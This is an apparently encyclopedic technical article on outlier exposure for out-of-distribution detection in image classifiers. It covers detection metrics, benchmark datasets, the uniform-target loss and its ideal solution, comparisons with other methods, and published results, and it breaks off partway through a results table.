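# Outlier exposure: training image classifiers to be unsure about a large pool of real images

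## What problem does outlier exposure try to solve?

Outlier exposure is a method of training classifiers, mostly image classifiers, to give low confidence to inputs that belong to none of their classes. The classifier learns its ordinary task from labelled images. Training also pushes its predictions on images from a large, unrelated collection, the auxiliary pool, toward equal probability for every class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced and named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*.

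An image classifier might have ten classes: aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If a user gives it a photograph of a house number, none of the ten labels is right, but the classifier has no output for "none of these". It outputs one probability for each class, and the ten must add up to 100%, so the full 100% is divided among wrong labels.

These probabilities come from the softmax function. The network first computes one number per class, called a logit. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit $f_i$ and divides by the total:

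$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{f_j}}$$

The classifier's confidence is the largest of the ten probabilities, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). With ten classes it cannot fall below 10%, and it rises quickly as the largest logit increases relative to the others. If the other nine logits are equal, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 69%, a lead of 5 gives 94%, and a lead of 8 gives 99.7%.

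Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct label on labelled images. Those images never include house numbers, so nothing in the training limits how far one logit can exceed the others on a house number. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a ten-class classifier had a confidence of 0.99 on a house number and 1.0 on an image from one of its own classes. The logits differed more, and the logarithm of the sum in the denominator above was 7.11 for the house number and 11.19 for the other image. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same amount to all ten leaves every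 probability unchanged.

In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) still treat overconfidence on unfamiliar images as the problem to solve, and they build their own detector within the outlier exposure framework.

### Scores and thresholds

An outlier is an image that belongs to none of the known classes, meaning those the classifier learns to recognise. Papers also call outliers out-of-distribution (OOD) and images of the known classes in-distribution. The distinction depends on an image's class, however odd the image looks. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark for detecting outliers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat a blurry dog as in-distribution if dogs are a known class. They call the blur covariate shift, a change in how images of known classes look.

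A detector computes a detection score for each image and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. For example, the detector might flag every image for which confidence is below 60%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method, and it became the field's standard baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

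The rule works better than you would expect from the 91% figure, because detection depends only on how images rank by confidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, which is far too high for images with no correct label. But most in-distribution images scored higher, so a threshold could separate the two groups fairly well. A score computed on a classifier trained in the ordinary way, without outliers, is called a post-hoc detector.

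### Measuring detection

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything still gets high accuracy when outliers are rare. Researchers therefore report three other measures. An invented set of ten images shows how each one works.

| Image | Group | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | in-distribution | 99% |
| Truck | in-distribution | 98% |
| Horse | in-distribution | 96% |
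| Frog | in-distribution | 94% |
| House number | outlier | 90% |
| Brick wall | outlier | 80% |
| Kitchen | outlier | 70% |
| Bottle | outlier | 60% |
| Blurred cat | in-distribution | 40% |
| Random noise | outlier | 30% |

AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more likely to be an outlier than a random in-distribution image. The five outliers and five in-distribution images make 25 pairs. The outlier has the lower confidence in 21 of them, and the four failures all involve the blurred cat, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. Random guessing gives 50%. This probability equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives AUROC its name. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.

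AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects how many of the flagged images really are outliers. To calculate it, we flag images one by one, starting from the lowest confidence, and record the share of flagged images that are outliers each time we reach a new outlier. The shares are 1/1 at the noise, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and, once the cat is flagged, 5/6, for an average of 81%. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. With five copies of every in-distribution image in the test, the AUROC stays at 84% while the AUPR drops to 52%. The test then has one outlier for every five in-distribution images, the ratio Hendrycks and colleagues use throughout their experiments. At that ratio, a random detector would have an AUPR of about 17%.

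FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single strict threshold. Papers use the same name for two versions of this metric.

In the version that Hendrycks and colleagues use, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. The toy set has only five outliers, so the threshold must catch all of them. That puts it just above the house number's 90%, where it also flags the cat. One false alarm among the five in-distribution images gives an FPR95 of 20%.

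Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) use the other version, which reverses the roles, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They set the threshold to keep 95% of the in-distribution images, then measure the share of outliers that pass. With the same images and scores as before, keeping the blurred cat requires a threshold just below 40%. Four of the five outliers pass, so the FPR95 is 80%.

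The discrepancy also appears in published results. Hendrycks et al. and Liu et al. each tested the MSP baseline on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with images of house numbers as the outliers. Both classifiers mislabel 5.16% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What FPR95 counts | CIFAR-10 images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of house numbers | House numbers accepted when the threshold keeps 95% of CIFAR-10 images |
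| FPR95 | 28.8% | 48.49% |
| AUROC | 91.8% | 91.89% |
| AUPR | 66.9% | 98.27% |

The AUROC figures agree almost exactly, since AUROC does not depend on which group counts as positive. The other two rows look like results from different detectors. The gap between 28.8% and 48.49% reflects only the choice of positive group, so FPR95 figures from the two traditions are not directly comparable, and the same is true of AUPR.

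*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out this mismatch and notes that some papers never state which group they treat as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) finds that studies citing one another switch between the two versions. Both versions are still in use. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) counts false alarms, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted outliers.

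An operator can set the threshold in the second version before deployment, since it needs only in-distribution images, and this is how Shen and colleagues describe the choice. The threshold in the first version depends on the outliers, so it changes from one test set to the next. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to that because a deployed system uses one threshold for all inputs. Their example is ODIN, the post-hoc detector of Liang and colleagues, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With one threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of object photographs, and 50.9% of the house numbers, despite an AUROC of 89.9% on the house numbers.

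### The datasets, and near and far outliers

The same few image collections recur throughout this research, sometimes as the known classes and sometimes as outliers.

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-100: the same number and size of photographs, in 100 classes that do not include the ten of CIFAR-10.
- SVHN: small colour photographs of house numbers, with the digits 0 to 9 as classes.
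- Textures: photographs of surface patterns.
- Places365: photographs of scenes in 365 categories.
- LSUN: photographs of scenes, with ten categories in the test set.
- Tiny ImageNet: a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet-1K: the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training images.

Researchers call outliers near if they resemble the known classes in content and style, and far if they clearly don't. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, because they also show individual objects such as bottles and apples. They count house numbers, textures, scenes and the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset as far. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same grouping.

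This scheme does not work for ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore group the ImageNet test outliers by how well existing detectors do on them. The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. The finding that near outliers are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the groups were defined.

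The distinction between near and far outliers matters less for the plain MSP baseline than one might expect. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 87.9% on CIFAR-100, a near set, and 87.8% on Places365, a far one. A CIFAR-100 classifier did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (75.4%), which is near, than on house numbers (71.4%), which are far. An ordinary classifier can be overconfident on images that look nothing like its training data, where a person would find the mistake most baffling.

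### From generated outliers to real ones

An obvious remedy is to show the classifier some outliers during training. Liang and colleagues considered this in 2017 but rejected it because they thought the possible outliers were endless and a network might have to be enormous to cover them. Their detector did not change how the classifier was trained.

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) instead added a penalty that grows as the classifier's predictions on outliers move away from equal probabilities. This method needs a source of outliers. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they scattered 100 outlier points over a wide square, and the classifier stayed overconfident in regions near the labelled data. When they drew 100 points from a smaller square around that data, confidence dropped everywhere outside the labelled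 region. They concluded that outliers close to the known classes are the most useful for training, and trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce artificial images, to supply them.

They also tried real images from a single dataset, but the results depended heavily on the pairing. A house-number classifier trained against CIFAR-10 images also detected nearly all outliers from other datasets. The reverse pairing failed because the classifier learned to recognise house numbers but learned little about outliers in general. With the threshold set to keep 95% of CIFAR-10 images, training a CIFAR-10 classifier against house numbers raised its detection of house numbers from 13.7% to 99.8%, but lowered its detection of LSUN scenes, which were not used in training, from 14.0% to 10.5%. Training against generated images instead raised LSUN detection to 39.1%.

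Even that number makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose the penalty's weight and other training settings, so the test outliers were not wholly unknown. Someone who deploys a classifier has no such sample of the outliers it will encounter.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich changed both parts of this design in December 2018. They replaced the generated images with a large, varied pool of real ones, which for the CIFAR classifiers came from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. They also kept the test outliers out of training and tuning. To choose the weight of the penalty, they used outliers they made themselves, which were random noise and known-class images that had been averaged together, cut into shuffled squares or inverted in colour. They kept the same settings for every test set. The classifier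 therefore had to detect kinds of outlier it had not been trained or tuned on, as it would in use.

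## How does training toward uniform predictions work?

Outlier exposure adds one term to the ordinary training loss. From here on, $f_k(x)$ is the probability that a classifier with $K$ classes gives to class $k$ for image $x$, and $z_k(x)$ is the logit behind that probability. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{labelled}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{pool}}\big[H(U; f(x'))\big], \qquad H(U; f) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k$$

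The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is large when the correct label $y$ gets a low probability. The second is also a cross-entropy, but its target is $U$, the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. In effect, every pool image is labelled one tenth aeroplane, one tenth automobile and so on. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the pool counts relative to the labelled task.

The penalty $H(U; f)$ reaches its minimum, $\ln K$, when all classes have the same probability, and it grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. Some papers write the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs only by the constant $\ln K$, so the training is the same. If some classes are much more common than others, the class frequencies could replace the uniform target, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

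### The effect on a single pool image

Since $\log f_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the penalty in terms of the logits is

$$H(U; f) = \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} z_k, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = f_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

Gradient descent lowers the logit of any class that has more than an equal share of the probability and raises the others. These changes shrink as the prediction flattens and reach zero when it is uniform.

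Suppose a ten-class classifier sees an image of a brick wall from the pool and assigns a probability of 0.91 to "truck" and 0.01 to each of the other nine classes. The penalty is about 4.15, compared with a minimum of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and nearly all of it comes from the nine small probabilities. The gradient is 0.81 on the truck logit and −0.09 on each of the others. Subtracting this gradient directly from the logits would shrink the truck logit's lead over the others from 4.51 to 3.61 and lower the classifier's confidence from 91% to 80%.

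The gradient changes the network's weights, which are used for every image. Making the prediction for one image of a brick wall more uniform therefore also changes the predictions for other images with similar features. Without this effect, training on the pool could not help with outliers outside it.

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first tried pushing down only the largest probability. This raised the probability of another class, which became the new top class and had to be pushed down in the next epoch. They solved this by pulling all the probabilities toward $1/K$ at once. Their final loss keeps the uniform target but measures the distance to it by the sum of absolute differences, and it adds a term that ties average confidence on labelled images to training accuracy.

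### What the ideal classifier computes

The penalty and the ordinary loss pull in opposite directions wherever the pool and the labelled data contain similar images. To find where they balance, imagine a classifier flexible enough to choose its prediction freely for every possible image. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of the labelled data at $x$, meaning roughly how common images like $x$ are there, and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of the pool. Let $p(k\mid x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an image from the labelled data. The contribution of $x$ to the expected loss is then

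$$-\sum_{k}\Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log f_k(x)$$

A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights in the brackets. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so the best prediction is

$$f_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k\mid x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

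Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove this result in slightly different notation in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In this result, the classifier's prediction is a weighted average of the correct class probabilities, with weight $s = p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}} + \lambda p_{\text{out}})$, and a uniform guess, with weight $1-s$.

For ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and an image whose class is unambiguous, the formula gives these values:

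| Density of the pool relative to the labelled data | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.70 |
| Ten times | 0.25 |
| A hundred times | 0.12 |

So the classifier learns the ratio between the density of its own data and the density of this particular pool, not how unusual an image is in general. A different pool would give a different ideal classifier, and any known-class images in the pool raise $p_{\text{out}}$ where confidence should stay high.

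Confidence can also be low because an image is ambiguous. If an image from the labelled data could equally well be a cat or a dog, the ideal confidence is 0.50 even if the pool contains nothing like it. The ideal confidence is also 0.50 for an unambiguous image where the pool is 2.5 times as dense as the labelled data, so the two cases cannot be distinguished by confidence alone.

The formula doesn't determine the prediction where both densities are negligible, because its numerator and denominator are both close to zero. Neither kind of training image appears there, so the training loss is the same whatever the classifier predicts. Its predictions for images in this region depend on its architecture and on how its learned features extend to them. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing a training distribution that covers every possible input, but a finite collection of photographs leaves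 out most possible pixel patterns.

In their own experiments, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the pool. At the threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted only 0.03% of house numbers but 92% of images made of uniform random noise. With OpenImages, a collection of about nine million varied photographs, as the pool, it accepted none of the noise. Neither pool contains noise, so the formula doesn't explain the difference. The varied pool gave the network features that generalized better.

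A small technical difference between the two sets of training images can make this training ineffective. Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that if the pool images had been shrunk with a different interpolation method from the labelled ones, the network learned to detect the traces of resizing. The penalty fell almost to its minimum, but detection of new outliers did not improve. The solution is still valid as a density ratio, because the traces do separate the two training sets.

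### Would an ordinary outlier detector do as well?

If outlier exposure estimates a density ratio, training a network to tell labelled images from pool images would be more direct. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare outlier exposure with two designs that do this.

A binary discriminator outputs one number, the probability that an image comes from the labelled data. Ideally this equals the weight $s$ above, with $\lambda$ as the assumed ratio of pool images to labelled images. If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the pool, no score can detect them better than $s$. The other design adds a "none of these" background class to the classifier and uses the pool images as its examples. One minus the probability of that class is again $s$.

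Outlier exposure uses a different score. Its ideal confidence is

$$\frac{1}{K} + s\Big[\max_k p(k\mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big]$$

which combines the density ratio with the classifier's certainty about the class. The other two designs can also include that certainty, by multiplying $s$ by the largest class probability.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the networks they compared with the same architecture and schedule, using OpenImages as the pool. The discriminator shared all its layers except the last with an ordinary classifier. The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of outliers accepted, averaged over five runs. The overall columns also include scenes, two kinds of noise and other photographs.

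| Method and score | CIFAR-10 classifier: all test sets | CIFAR-100 images | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classifier: all test sets | CIFAR-10 images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 15.5 | 54.4 | 11.4 | 35.2 | 83.5 | 45.3 |
| Background class, $s$ only | 19.2 | 73.0 | 3.9 | 31.1 | 93.9 | 11.9 |
| Background class, $s$ × class certainty | 16.0 | 55.4 | 8.5 | 35.5 | 83.4 | 40.1 |
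| Shared discriminator, $s$ only | 20.5 | 77.2 | 5.3 | 32.2 | 95.1 | 13.4 |
| Shared discriminator, $s$ × class certainty | 16.3 | 57.1 | 8.8 | 33.1 | 83.3 | 35.9 |

The choice of score matters more than the choice of training method. The scores that use only $s$ are much better on house numbers and much worse on the other CIFAR set. In one run with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the discriminator's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 47.8%, slightly worse than chance. Photographs from the two CIFAR sets look alike compared with those from OpenImages, so the density ratio is of little use for telling them apart. The classifier's uncertainty about the class provides some of the information that the ratio lacks.

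This weakness depends on the pool. When the pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection the CIFAR images came from, the discriminator on a CIFAR-10 network accepted 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images and outlier exposure accepted 26.1%. A likely reason is that these pool images differ from CIFAR photographs mainly in content, so the discriminator has to rely on content.

Across five combinations of known classes and pool, including one based on ImageNet, the average acceptance rate was 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for the background class and 18.9% for the shared discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is consistently better. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive even with outlier exposure, but they gave no figures for this. Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence because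 they matched the training and reported the figures.

Sharing layers with the classifier helps the discriminator. In the same set of runs on CIFAR-10, a discriminator trained as a separate network accepted 23.5% of outliers on average, compared with 19.6% for one that shared layers. Sharing can also help the classifier, even without training its class probabilities toward uniform. Using only the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence to detect outliers, 29.3% were accepted when it shared layers with a discriminator, compared with 53.0% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison showed almost no gain.

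The designs clearly differ in two situations, the first of which is hypothetical. Suppose a classifier must name the country that issued a one-euro coin, and half the photographs show the side that is identical in every country. The correct prediction for those photographs is uniform. If the pool consists of poker chips, the correct prediction for a chip is also uniform, so a classifier with outlier exposure cannot tell these coins from the chips. A discriminator or a background class can do so easily. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend one of those two, with $s$ multiplied by class certainty, as the safest choice when little is known about the outliers.

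A second difference between the methods arises when labels are scarce. A discriminator can learn from unlabelled images of the known classes, but the standard form of outlier exposure cannot use them. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels and OpenImages was the pool, outlier exposure accepted 86.4% of outliers as images of known classes, compared with 28.4% for the shared discriminator.

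### The training recipe

In the standard set-up for the CIFAR datasets, one training step goes as follows.

1. Take 128 labelled images and 256 pool images.
2. Run all 384 through the same network.
3. Average the cross-entropy with the correct label over the 128, and $H(U; f)$ over the 256.
4. Multiply the second average by $\lambda$ and add it to the first.
5. Compute the gradient of the sum and update the weights once.

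Because each group has its own average, using twice as many pool images only makes the estimate of the penalty less noisy and does not double their influence.

Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to classifiers that were already trained. For CIFAR, they trained a Wide Residual Network, a common type of image classifier, in the ordinary way for 100 epochs (passes through the labelled images), then fine-tuned all its weights with outlier exposure for ten more. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and began fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original rate. They fine-tuned a larger scene classifier, trained on Places365, for five epochs, with 512 pool images per step.

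Fine-tuning uses little of the pool. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 391 steps per epoch, so ten epochs use about a million pool images. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly state that their experiments often used around 1% of the 80 million available.

Training from scratch with the pool gives better detection than fine-tuning with it. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate (FPR95) was 34.94% after ordinary training, 9.50% after fine-tuning and 6.15% after training from scratch. Hendrycks and colleagues still fine-tuned in most experiments, because training from scratch takes longer and sometimes needs more GPU memory. Comparisons between papers often mix the two procedures, which can make one method look better than it is.

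For unambiguous images, the ideal formula implies that the choice of $\lambda$ hardly affects detection. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence on all of them but leaves their order unchanged, and detection depends only on order. Bitterwolf and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 with OpenImages as the pool, apparently with one run per value. The average share of outliers accepted stayed between 14% and 16% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it fell from 52% at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 36% at 0.5 and 33% at 2.

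Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from noise and house numbers, while the acceptance rate for CIFAR-10 images stayed above 82% throughout. The classifier gets almost a quarter of its labelled test images wrong, so many images are ambiguous to it, and $\lambda$ does affect the order of ambiguous images. A weak penalty may also leave the network further from the ideal solution after a fixed number of steps. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

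### Using every probability in the score

After training, the simplest detection score is still confidence. But training flattens all the probabilities, and confidence uses only one of them, so Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the penalty itself, $H(U; f)$, as a score. Images with a low penalty have nearly uniform predictions, so the detector treats them as outliers.

Two invented predictions show how confidence differs from $H(U; f)$. One image gets 0.50 for cat, 0.42 for dog and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. Another gets 0.50 for cat and about 0.056 for each of the other nine. Both have a confidence of 50%, but $H(U; f)$ is 3.84 for the first and 2.67 for the second, which is close to the minimum of 2.30. The first looks like a prediction for an ambiguous pet, while the second looks like one that the training has pushed toward uniform.

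This works because, in the ideal formula, a class that an image cannot belong to gets a probability of exactly $(1-s)/K$, so the many small probabilities measure how strongly the image resembles the pool. This is true even if two plausible classes split the rest between them. With 200 classes, there are close to 200 such measurements to average.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two scores on the same fine-tuned networks. The figures are FPR95 in percent, again counted as false alarms.

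| Known classes | Number of classes | Confidence | $H(U; f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.50 | 9.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 38.50 | 33.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 13.99 | 7.45 |
| Places365 | 365 | 28.21 | 19.58 |

The gain is small with ten classes and larger with hundreds. The largest gain was on random Gaussian noise shown to the Tiny ImageNet classifier, where changing the score raised the AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1%. The change needs no further training, but many later papers still score outlier exposure by confidence, which may understate how well it works on tasks with many classes.

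### Training the level of the logits as well

The gradients of the uniform penalty with respect to the logits sum to zero. In the brick-wall example, the 0.81 on the truck logit cancels the nine values of −0.09 on the other logits. The penalty therefore changes the differences between logits but does not directly raise or lower their overall level, although that level also carries information about outliers.

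Liu and colleagues train it directly. They define the energy of an image as $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is low when the logits are high, and replace the uniform penalty with

$$\max\big(0,\; E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}})\big)^2$$

The first part penalises labelled images only when their energy is above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$. The second penalises pool images only when their energy is below a higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −23 and −5, for example, a labelled image at −11.19 would get a penalty of about 139 and a pool image at −7.11 a penalty of about 4.5. After training, the energy also serves as the detection score.

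Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs with either the outlier exposure loss or an energy loss. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the networks also accepted an average of 8.53% of outliers after outlier exposure and 3.32% after energy training, across six test sets. But those sets contained scenes, textures and house numbers, and none closely resembled CIFAR-10.

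Bitterwolf and colleagues report less favourable findings for energy training. They prove that the ideal energy falls linearly as $s$ rises, so the method is another way to train a binary discriminator. In their tests, which include the other CIFAR dataset, energy training had a lower average acceptance rate than outlier exposure in only one of four comparisons. With OpenImages as the pool and CIFAR-10 as the known classes, energy training accepted 65.6% of CIFAR-100 images, while outlier exposure accepted 54.1%. The discriminator showed the same weakness on near outliers.

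However, the comparison is not quite even. For OpenImages, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the outlier exposure networks from scratch but fine-tuned the energy networks for ten epochs. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with 80 Million Tiny Images, their outlier exposure classifier had the 4.26% error rate that Hendrycks and colleagues report for training from scratch. The advantage of training from scratch and the choice of test outliers probably each explain some of the difference from the results of Liu and colleagues.

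### Is uniform the right target?

An outlier image of a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but the uniform target gives both classes the same probability. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that ignoring such similarities makes detection worse, a problem they call over-softening.

Their argument starts from the gradient $f_k - 1/K$. If class $i$ has a higher probability than class $j$, a small step of size $\eta$ reduces the gap between their logits by $\eta(f_i - f_j)$, so training steadily removes the differences that show which known class an outlier resembles. They then derive an upper limit on the separation between groups, which is the average confidence on in-distribution images minus the average on outliers. From this limit they conclude that shrinking an outlier's logit gaps moderately helps, but shrinking them too much hurts.

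The second half of that claim does not follow from the mathematics, which only puts an upper limit on how good the separation can be. Showing how good it is would require a lower limit. If the predictions on in-distribution images stay fixed, the main terms of the upper limit are most favourable when every outlier prediction is exactly uniform, because confidence on outliers can't go lower than $1/K$. Any harm would have to come through the shared weights, an effect the theorem does not cover. For instance, training the classifier to make uniform predictions on truck-like pool images could plausibly reduce its confidence on real trucks.

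The proposed method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax. For the brick wall, which the network gives a 91% probability of being a truck, a temperature of 2 produces a target of 51% for truck and about 5% for each other class. This reduces the gradient on the truck logit from 0.81 to 0.40. Training also adjusts $T$, either jointly with the network's weights or in alternating steps, to bring the softened predictions closer to uniform. $T$ is not used after training.

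The target changes with the prediction. After the prediction for the wall falls to 80%, the next target is even softer, so training pushes less strongly toward uniform but never stops. In Wan and colleagues' examples, the target for a school bus keeps a relatively high probability for "truck", while the target for an apron, which resembles none of the ten classes, is almost flat.

The tests used the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark and ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The table gives FPR95 as the percentage of outliers accepted, with $T$ and the weights trained jointly. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K served as its outlier pool.

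| Known classes | Near outliers: uniform target | Near outliers: AOE | Far outliers: uniform target | Far outliers: AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.84 | 17.44 | 13.13 | 10.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.73 | 30.09 | 54.82 | 46.12 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.55 | 50.83 | 35.18 | 33.08 |

Wan and colleagues also added their targets to three later variants of outlier exposure. The average acceptance rate fell in every comparison, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs.

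AOE's one large gain, on far outliers for CIFAR-100, was with ResNet-18. With a Wide Residual Network, the uniform target already achieved 36.30% and AOE reached 35.04%, so changing the network helped far more than changing the target. On ResNet-18, random soft labels, which contain no information about likeness, lowered the rate from 54.82% to 50.19%, about half of AOE's improvement. Random labels did not help with far outliers on CIFAR-10, but AOE did, so preserving likeness may still account for part of the effect.

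Two training methods that use no outliers, LogitNorm and T2FNorm, did better than AOE on part of AOE's own benchmark. They accepted about 25% of the far outliers for ImageNet-200, compared with 33% for AOE.

Wan and colleagues note that AOE has little advantage over the original loss when the pool images are very unlike the known classes, because the softened predictions are then close to uniform anyway. They expect AOE to help most when the pool contains images that partly resemble the known classes, and they suggest giving such images more weight in future work.

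## How much better does the classifier detect outliers it never saw?

Outlier exposure is useful only if it improves detection of outliers that were not used in training or tuning. In the first experiments, it improved detection by a large amount on average. Later comparisons showed smaller improvements, and on one benchmark it made detection of far outliers slightly worse.

### The results of 2018

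Hendrycks and colleagues tested five image classifiers, one trained on each of SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365 (scenes). The Places365 classifier was a ResNet-18 and the other four were Wide ResNets. The pool for SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets was 80 Million Tiny Images. Tiny ImageNet and Places365 needed larger images, so their pool was ImageNet-22K (about 22,000 classes) without the images in ImageNet-1K.

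Each figure below is an average over ten runs and eight sets of test outliers (nine for SVHN). The detection score is always the classifier's confidence, and FPR95 measures the rate of false alarms.

| Known classes | AUROC: ordinary training | AUROC: outlier exposure | FPR95: ordinary training | FPR95: outlier exposure | AUPR: ordinary training | AUPR: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
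| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 59.2 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 30.1 | 58.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 79.3 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 33.1 | 71.0 |

Suppose 1,000 in-distribution images arrive along with 200 outliers, and the threshold is set so that 190 of the outliers are flagged. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier would also flag about 349 in-distribution images, so only 35% of the flagged images would be outliers. After outlier exposure, it would flag about 95 in-distribution images, and 67% of the flagged images would be outliers. For CIFAR-100, that share would rise from 23% to 33%.

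The improvement occurred with more than one network design. With an All Convolutional Network, an older and simpler type of classifier, the average AUROC rose from 90.1% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 85.3% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure also improved the confidence branch, a detector that does not use class probabilities. The branch is an extra output trained on labelled images alone to estimate how reliable the network's prediction is. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUROC of 86.9%, against 84.4% for the same network's confidence. Fine-tuning the branch to give low values on pool images raised its AUROC to 93.7%.

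### Inside the averages

Three of the eight test sets for every classifier except the SVHN one contain only computer-generated patterns: Gaussian noise, pixels set at random to one of two values, and blobs. Ordinary classifiers can do worse than guessing on such images. The Places365 classifier had an AUROC of 41.9% on the blobs, and outlier exposure raised it to 100%. The average gain on these three sets differs from the average gain on the other five.

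| Known classes | AUROC on three synthetic sets: ordinary | Outlier exposure | AUROC on the other five sets: ordinary | Outlier exposure |
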